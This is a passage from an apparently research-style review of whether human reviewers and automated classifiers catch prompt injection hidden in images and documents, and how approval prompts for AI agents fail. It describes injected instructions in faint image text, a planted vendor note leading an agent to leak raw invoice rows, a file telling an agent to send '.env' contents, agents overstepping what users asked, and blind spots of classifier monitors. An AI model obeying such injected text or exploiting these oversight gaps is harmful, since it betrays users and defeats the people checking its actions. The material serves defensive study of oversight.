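| Zhao and colleagues, up to 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 1.9 | 32% |
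| Zhao and colleagues, up to 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 | 7% |

The quiz participants had the highest hit rate but performed worst when false alarms were also counted. The groups saw different images, so these results do not show that one group was better at noticing alterations.

The estimates in the table are rough because they come from averages over people who may have had different thresholds, and because d′ is unstable when the false-alarm rate is very low. If participants had wrongly flagged 4% of the clean images in the 16-level test instead of 2%, d′ would have been about 1.5 instead of 1.9. The estimated hit rates also depend on the normal-curve assumption. Still, the fall between 16 and 8 levels is large, and participants in both conditions knew to look for alterations.

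The subtler change also made the attack less successful, but how much less depended on the model. Against Grok 4.7, the success rate fell from 100% at 16 levels to 98% at 8. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it fell from 94% to 69%. So for at least one recent model, an attacker could make the alteration much harder for people to see with almost no drop in the success rate.

An attack counted as successful if the model's description matched the picture the attacker had chosen, not if the model followed a hidden instruction. The results also cannot predict how often people would notice text of a given contrast, because text and noise look different. Eight levels of noise can disappear into the texture of grass or hair, while letters 8 levels darker than a plain wall have regular edges that people may notice. The same letters could be harder to find than the noise if they were tiny or in a corner.

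### Uninformed viewers and people told to search

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the reviewer's task by using hidden words. Its dataset, CamHarmTI, contains more than 4,500 social media posts, each with a large word camouflaged in a picture. In one picture of a family on a beach, the people, their hair and the picnic mats form the word "die". The word completes a visible sentence and, together with the caption, makes a harmless-looking post harmful. Some pictures spell out the word with objects such as seashells, some suggest the letters through the whole scene, and others show the letters slightly darker than their surroundings.

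The researchers first showed six posts each to 114 people and asked whether each post was harmful, without saying that the pictures might contain hidden words. The 97 people on phones were correct 70% to 89% of the time, depending on the kind of camouflage, and the 17 on desktop computers 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, four other people each inspected 300 posts after being told to look for camouflaged words, and they read 95.75% to 98.25% of the words.

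The searchers scored between about 9 and 31 percentage points higher than the uninformed viewers, depending on the device and the kind of camouflage, but this difference can't be credited to the warning alone because the two groups did different tasks. The uninformed viewers judged whether a post was harmful, while the searchers read a word. Someone might guess that a post was harmful from the unfinished sentence without finding the word, or find the word and see nothing wrong with the post. Li and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for the uninformed viewers, so it is unclear whether some of these viewers were quick to call any odd post harmful.

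The searchers could read nearly all of these words. If an uninformed viewer missed one, the cause was therefore more likely to be inattention or misunderstanding than poor eyesight, and a warning or a closer look could help.

Uninformed viewers did far better here than in Kelly and colleagues' survey, where 2 of 78 identified the tampering. The two scores measure different things, but differences between the tasks also help to explain the gap. CamHarmTI's words are large and bold, and the unfinished sentence encourages people to look for what is missing. The question about harm also gave them a reason to think about what the picture meant. In the survey, participants had to recognise faint dots as a sign of an attack that most of them had never heard of.

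Reviewers may not get such encouragement. A moderator checking for nudity has no reason to read small print on a shop sign, and a clerk checking that an invoice adds up may ignore its margins. Telling them that images can contain instructions for a model takes little effort and gives them a reason to look. The quiz results suggest that this would also lead to more false alarms.

In CamHarmTI, people could read words that models missed, which is the reverse of the problem with Goodside's white square. The best of the 12 models recognised only 2.1% of the words formed by whole scenes. These results show that people and models do not fail on the same images. People's advantage may not last, because all 12 models date from 2025 or earlier and training one of them on similar images greatly improved its performance.

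### What disappears in a small image

The size of the image a reviewer sees also matters. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduced DecoyBench, a set of 300 images that each contain two short texts printed on top of each other, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people wrote down everything they could read, with no time limit and at any viewing distance they liked.

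At 512 by 512 pixels, participants read 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones. At 64 by 64 pixels, they read none of the outlined texts but 98.7% of the shaded ones. The six models tested could not read the outlined text at the smaller size either.

The models also failed, which suggests that the outlines were no longer in the image. Reducing the number of pixels, as the researchers did, permanently removes fine detail. A reviewer may still be able to zoom in on a full-resolution image shown in a small window. But if a moderation tool stores and displays a 64-pixel thumbnail while the model receives the original, the moderator cannot read the small text.

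Shrinking an image can make large, soft letters easier to read, because the letters remain visible while the sharp details that distract from them can disappear. At 512 pixels, the models read most of the outlined texts but at most 1% of the shaded ones. At 64 pixels, they read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded texts. The text a model reads can therefore depend on the size of the image that software passes to it.

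This may also help explain why people who viewed CamHarmTI images on phones did better than those who used desktop computers, particularly on words made by darkening parts of the picture (89% against 68%). Li and colleagues suggest that screen size and pixel density played a part. The difference could have other causes, since only 17 people used desktops and the study didn't randomly assign people to devices. A reviewer looking for both fine print and large, blended letters would do well to view an image at more than one size.

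### The missing test of faint instructions

None of these experiments tested whether people notice faint instructions while doing a reviewer's normal job. Li and colleagues used words and did not warn their first group about them, but they reported no false-alarm rate. Kelly and colleagues measured false alarms only after explaining the attack, and their images hid pictures rather than words. Zhao and colleagues also measured false alarms, but they used noise and told people to look for it. A direct test would use written instructions, give no warning and measure false alarms. For example, participants might check invoices for errors, while a few of the invoices contained instructions to a model at different sizes and contrast ratios.

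Such a test would need many people, because anyone who finds a hidden instruction, or hears about it afterwards, will look at the next document differently, so each person can be tested only once. If 60 people each checked one altered invoice and nobody noticed the text, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of noticing was below about 5%. To show that it was below 1%, they would need about 300 people with no detections. Those 300 people would cover only one text size and contrast, on the screens used in the test.

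The test would be more informative if researchers also gave the same images to current models and compared the faintest text that people notice with the faintest text that a model reads and follows. Testing a second group of people, who are told to search for hidden text, would show how much of any gap comes from attention rather than eyesight.

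## Experiments on searching for rare targets, and what they imply for upload moderation

People can approve an image containing embedded text even when they are able to see the text. They may have stopped searching carefully because such text is very rare, or they may be looking for something else. Psychologists have studied both causes, mainly with airport baggage and medical scans, so most of their data are about how people find weapons, tools and tumours.

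### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays that loosely resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that each time a searcher correctly reports no target, she is encouraged to give up a little sooner on the next display, until she stops before she would normally have found a target.

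Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often notice the target just after they have answered. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 blurred grey pictures of objects. Half of the participants could not change their answers, and their miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. The others could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their miss rate rose from 4% to 10% over the same range.

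An undo button is therefore a simple addition to a moderation tool, but it may help less in practice. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. An undo button also doesn't help a moderator who never noticed the text.

Eye tracking helps explain why people miss rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search groups of 24 letters for a T or an O, each present in about 10% of displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that had one, and in about another 14% they looked straight at it and still answered that there was none. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most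 misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it among 125 new screeners, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found it among expert readers of mammograms in a working clinic. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. They point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while airport screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag.

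Hidden text in uploads could be far rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs in which people played a game searching for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

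### A gorilla in a lung scan

Participants in these experiments knew what they were looking for. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each radiologist examined five CT scans of 100 to 500 images, with about ten nodules per scan. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and 12 of them looked directly at it.

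The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* reports that all the radiologists saw the gorilla when the researchers showed them the image again, so poor eyesight was not the cause of the earlier misses. None of the untrained volunteers who did the same task reported the gorilla, which suggests that expertise may have helped a little.

Only 24 radiologists took part, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. That rate also applies only to one gorilla in one kind of scan. The gorilla was dark, while the nodules the radiologists were looking for are bright. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, explain that people more often notice an unexpected object when it resembles what they are looking for. By this reasoning, a moderator who checks captions for threats should be more likely to notice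 a stray instruction than one who checks photographs for nudity.

Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 medical studies and concluded that many of them did not clearly measure inattentional blindness. In one, the gorilla appeared in three images, so anyone who spotted the first would have been watching for the others. The difference between expected and unexpected targets matters in practice because scores on attention tests predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect, but barely predict whether they notice something truly unexpected. An organisation therefore probably can't solve the problem by hiring more attentive moderators, but it can tell moderators what to expect.

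An MRI study that Hults and colleagues describe gives some idea of how much this could help. All 60 patients had known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Since every patient had a lesion, the comparison can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause.

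### Time at the screen

Attention is also thought to fade over a shift. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time. Many laboratory studies have since found a similar decline. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites one in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes.

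The best evidence from real work contradicts this. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used records from an English trial in which 360 experts examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Cancer detection did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most experts more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 55.1 at the end.

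Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and in one half of the trial they read them in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as time went on, so the decline was not caused by harder cases coming first. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the experts' ability stayed the same while they became more reluctant to recall anyone. In an observational study of 610,104 women in Norway, the same tendency seems to have done little harm. Over the first 100 cases, unnecessary recalls fell by 19% and correct ones by 5%.

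*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An uploaded image also stays on the screen, so in this respect moderation is more like mammography than Mackworth's clock. But the English experts chose their own pace and breaks, which few moderators can do.

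### Moderation as a job

*Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025) describes a study by Tania Chatterjee in which social media moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each. Workers in Colombia and Kenya reported 7 to 12 seconds per case and 700 to 1,000 cases per shift, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of a 2025 report by the labour-rights group Equidem. A TikTok moderator in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) had a target of 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each.

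These figures are rough and come from workers, not from platforms or regulators. A thousand cases at 12 seconds each take little more than three hours, so the 12-second figure may leave out some of the work on each case. The workers do agree that the work is fast and that employers enforce the pace. TikTok moderators who missed the target could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. That gives a moderator good reason not to enlarge an image that already looks harmless.

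The Indian moderators reviewed material that an algorithm or a user had flagged. A holiday photograph with faint instructions in the sky will probably offend nobody and contains no violence or nudity for software to detect, so it may never reach a moderator. A moderator who does see it has to judge it by the platform's rules, and unless those rules prohibit text aimed at a model, she could read every word and correctly approve the image.

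A company that checks images before giving them to its own model can send every upload to a reviewer and tell her to look for such text. Her job is then closer to an airport screener's, so the prevalence effect becomes relevant. The effect doesn't apply to a moderator who hasn't been told to look for the text, because she isn't searching for it. She is more like the radiologists who missed the gorilla while looking for lung nodules.

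The prevalence effect has appeared with so many kinds of material that it very likely applies to hidden text too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists letters, luggage, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. The size of the effect for hidden text is harder to predict, because airport screeners learn what guns and knives look like, while an instruction to a model can be in any wording, typeface or language.

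### One million uploads

Suppose a company receives a million uploads, of which 100 carry hidden text. Its reviewers flag 57% of those and 37% of the harmless ones, roughly the rates from Kelly and colleagues' quiz. They catch 57 of the 100, compared with about 37 if they had flagged 37% of all uploads at random, and they wrongly flag about 370,000 harmless uploads.

The rates come from a different task, in which people looked for hidden pictures and altered images were common. If only one image in 10,000 were altered, reviewers would almost certainly flag a smaller share of both altered and unaltered images. The table shows how the result changes with other rates.

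| Assumed rates | Hidden texts caught, out of 100 | Harmless uploads flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% hits, 37% false alarms | 57 | 370,000 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 57% hits, 1% false alarms | 57 | 10,000 | 1 in 176 |
| 3% hits, 1% false alarms | 3 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 69% hits, 0.06% false alarms | 69 | 600 | 1 in 10 |

Reviewers would have to be much more sensitive to achieve the rates in the second row than those in the first. Keeping a 57% hit rate with only 1% false alarms requires a d′ of about 2.5, compared with 0.5 in the quiz. If the quiz participants had only become stricter about what they flagged, their rates would have been those in the third row. The last row uses the rates of Fleck and Mitroff's participants at 2% prevalence when they could not correct their answers. Those participants were looking for visible tools, so their rates are a reasonable guide to how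 well reviewers would find large, legible instructions that they know to look for, but a poor guide to how well they would find near-white text.

At 1,500 items a shift, reviewing a million uploads takes about 667 shifts. Rechecking 370,000 flagged uploads would take another 247, and rechecking 10,000 would take 7. Each reviewer would encounter a genuine hidden text about once in seven shifts, compared with 15 times a shift at the 1% prevalence that Wolfe and colleagues called rare.

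### Inserting known test items

Airports already make threats seem more common than they are. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how X-ray machines add artificial threats to the images of real bags, then tell the screener whether she found the threat in time. Many countries require this system, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

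Becker and colleagues tested whether such items also help people find real targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, they added 50 test items to 150 ordinary displays and told participants after each test item whether they had missed anything. Hits on the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Participants looked sooner at letters that resembled the target used in most of the test items, but they did not look at more letters.

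In another of their experiments, all the test items contained the same one of two possible targets, and people got no better at finding the other. This is a drawback when attacks vary. Testing moderators only with black text on signs, for example, may not help them find pale text in a margin.

Raising prevalence with test items would also require many of them. Becker and colleagues used one for every three to five ordinary displays. Even with one for every five uploads, a moderator with 1,500 uploads would have 300 more items to inspect, which would take about an hour and a half. Fifteen test items a shift would be manageable, but they would raise prevalence only to about 1%, and at that level Wolfe and colleagues' participants still missed 30% of targets. They would be more useful for measuring a moderator's hit rate. After a week of five shifts, a manager would know that rate to within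 about 11 percentage points for the kind of text in the test items.

Earlier results were less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers had tried. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which increased false alarms as well as hits. In 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases made screening no more sensitive than having two people read each case.

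### Breaks and slower work

Rules on breaks are based on the assumption that attention fades. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite requirements for a break every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. They found no gain in cancer detection after a break, but recalls rose again. They calculate that in a national programme screening 2 million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start and end of a long session amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. They also describe an airport test in which screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time found the same share of artificial threats as those who worked for up to 60.

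There is little evidence that breaks help moderators catch more hidden text, but moderators may still need them because much of what they look at is distressing.

Forcing people to slow down has not worked well either. Becker and colleagues report that the prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Those participants could already take as long as they liked, whereas a moderator with a quota of 1,500 might only be able to zoom in if given extra time.

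### Second readers

Suppose two moderators judged every upload independently, each with the quiz's rates. If the company acted when either flagged an upload, they would catch about 82 of the 100 hidden texts instead of 57, but they would also flag about 603,000 harmless uploads. If the company acted only when both agreed, they would flag about 137,000 harmless uploads but catch only 32 hidden texts. Either way, the first look would take twice as many shifts, more than 1,300.

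Two people's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed the same kind of target both times in 12.8% of displays, almost twice the 6.8% that chance would predict. Some targets are easy to miss, and text too faint to see is the extreme case. Becker and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether double reading reduces the prevalence effect, and they warn that double reading may cost too much in practice.

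A second reader with different instructions looks more promising. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers for whom the unexpected object is relevant or at least expected. One moderator could apply the platform's usual rules while another looked only for writing. The second could check a random sample if the company could not afford to have every image reviewed twice.

### Sending people fewer images

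Software can also choose which images people see. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a security research centre, describes machines that mark areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives so that a screener can examine them more closely.

As an invented example, a filter for hidden text might forward 90 of the 100 altered uploads and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then inspect about 10,100 images instead of a million, which would take seven shifts instead of 667. Prevalence would rise from 0.01% to about 0.9%, still low enough for the effect that Wolfe and colleagues found. At the quiz's rates, reviewers would catch about 51 hidden texts and wrongly flag about 3,700 uploads.

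A filter that forwarded every image containing text would help much less. If half of all uploads contain some writing, as in the LAION-2B collection, people would still have to inspect half a million images, and prevalence would rise only to 0.02%. A more selective filter has to judge what the text is for, or at least recognise wording that sounds like an instruction. Any image it doesn't forward reaches the model without human inspection. In the example, these images would include 10 of the 100 with hidden text, and an attacker who could test images against the filter would try to make sure his were among them.

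## Experiments and usage data on approving agent actions

An instruction hidden in an image usually does little harm until a model acts on it, and many agents need a person's approval to act. A reviewer who missed the text or never saw the image therefore gets another chance to stop the attack.

### What the prompt leaves out

An approval prompt usually omits the image or document behind the request, but this matters little when the action is obviously harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that reads a file telling it to send the contents of ".env", a file where programmers often keep passwords, to an outside address. A reviewer doesn't need to see the instruction to know that the user didn't ask for this. The same would be true if the instruction were written in near-white letters in a screenshot.

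Other harmful actions look like part of the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse unless she knows how the agent made the file. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, the reviewer can see the problem in the request itself.

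The earlier example of a scanned invoice with a false bank account number in faint text falls somewhere between the two. The false number may be on the approval screen, but it looks like any other account number.

Some prompts are also hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80 reports, nobody reviewed the action before it went ahead, for example because the user had switched the prompts off.

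### One dangerous command in a long session

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. The largest experiment on it is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that software would replace most of the product's approval prompts.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a workspace built for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed.)

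The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when the command would appear. If hasty testers got through more prompts, the drop may be partly due to a higher share of hasty testers in the late group, and not only to fatigue.

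With so many participants, the margin of error is small, putting the overall rate between about 12% and 16%. The more serious doubts are about how well the experiment represents ordinary use. Anthropic was testing its own product, in an article explaining why customers should use it. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test workspace could do real damage. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers behaved similarly, late in a session they were refusing a plainly dangerous command hardly more often than a routine one.

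The experiment shows how people handle text commands when the danger is fully readable. It used no images, so it can't show whether people notice text embedded in an image. A harmful action that makes sense only in light of an unseen image should be harder to catch.

No independent group appears to have repeated the study. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation makes people careless and that auto mode is the better option. He also notes that auto mode missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about prompt injection.

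### What an approval rate measures

Anthropic also published usage data showing that people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in its earlier post. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

An approval rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people make. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusals are also ambiguous, since a user may reject a safe command because they prefer to do the job another way.

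Users are much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, and reject 39% of them. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A plan may also contain more to disagree with, such as a missing feature or an approach the user dislikes. Anthropic does not report how many harmful plans users caught, so the 39%, like the 97%, does not measure accuracy.

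Plan approval has a further weakness against hidden text, because the user may approve a plan before the agent opens the image containing the instruction. The plan would then contain nothing harmful, and it would protect the user only if a person or software compared the agent's later actions with it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) concludes from an experiment that asking people less often is not enough to make them careful. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

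The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, by 20.1 percentage points, than those who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they often agreed. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Human reviewers also did better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. The published differences imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% or so for the automated reviewer, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The figure in Anthropic's study was 13.6%. Yan's participants read descriptions of everyday actions, had just judged examples of each kind, and faced a problem in more than a third of prompts, while Anthropic's testers faced one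 in a whole session. People tend to miss rare targets, which would favour Yan's participants, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Experiments on approval prompts therefore don't cover a large share of what agents do.

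Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than the tester study, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model judged how harmful each action was.

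### Telling the reviewer more

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a more detailed prompt helps. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

The simplest interface showed a short description of the action. Another showed exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement did not include whether this broke the user's instruction.

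The table gives the results, with d′, the measure of sensitivity used earlier, calculated from the two approval rates.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
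| Same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

People given more information refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, but they also became better at telling the two apart. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain than that of adding facts. After adjustment, the last two interfaces differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When the harm depended on several steps in sequence, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these interfaces.

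Participants also took about twice as long to answer the fuller prompts as the plain one. For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, going from 16 seconds to 33 would add almost half an hour. The participants made only 12 decisions and knew that their job was to judge requests, so they had little chance to tire.

None of the interfaces showed an image, but the same approach could help with the altered invoice. A prompt could show that the account number came from the scanned page and differs from the supplier's number on file. The reviewer could then object without seeing the faint text. Software would have to trace the number's origin and make the comparison, and it would sometimes fail. In a separate test without human participants, Hossain and colleagues' monitor for such consequences detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

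### Watching an agent and checking its work

Some agents let the user watch as they work, so she sees the pages they visit as well as the actions they propose. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well this protects people from dark patterns. These are web designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and confusingly worded questions, that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make.

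Their 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing eight others. Each task contained one dark pattern, but the researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. While watching, participants could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping the task.

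Supervision improved the avoidance rate in 10 of the 16 tasks, made no difference in 4 where everyone already succeeded, and lowered it in 2. The share of people who avoided a harmful default setting rose from 33% to 80%, while the share who avoided being pressed into unnecessary registration on websites fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result could change a rate by around 9 points.

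The agent may deserve some of the credit. In an earlier test, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. In those 5 tasks, where the user's decision mattered most, between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided the manipulation.

Participants often protected themselves by ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, without working out what was wrong with the page. They also focused more on whatever the agent had selected than on the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. This suggests that people may also miss embedded text, which may be in a part of the page that the agent never clicks. However, participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly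 asked them to confirm it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people who return to an agent's finished work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

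The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This could help an attacker, because an agent that follows an injected instruction may still take sensible-looking steps.

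For the final study, the researchers built a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the supporting text and screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. Judging from the published figures, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

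Showing reviewers more of what a model received can make them more confident without making them more likely to find the problem.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had an error that the checks did not detect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

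Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 undetected errors for which results were available. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 5 cases, they produced output that exposed the error but did not recognise what it meant.

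Seeing the agent fail may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 undetected errors that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer who has just caught a hidden instruction will check the next item most carefully and may soon become less careful again.

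### Software that reviews actions

Auto mode has two main defences. A scanner examines what the agent reads, including files and web pages, and warns the agent if something looks like an injected instruction. A separate model, the classifier, judges risky actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds the files, pages and images that the agent has read so that an injected instruction can't influence the classifier directly.

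The classifier can therefore miss some of the same things as a person looking at an approval prompt. Anthropic concedes that if the agent proposes to cancel a job by number, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. By the same reasoning, it may be unable to tell whether a bank account number came from the supplier's records or from faint text on an invoice. But it has the whole sequence of actions to work from, and it doesn't get tired.

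In Anthropic's early tests of auto mode, the share of dangerous actions missed varied with the kind of danger. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic's post says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

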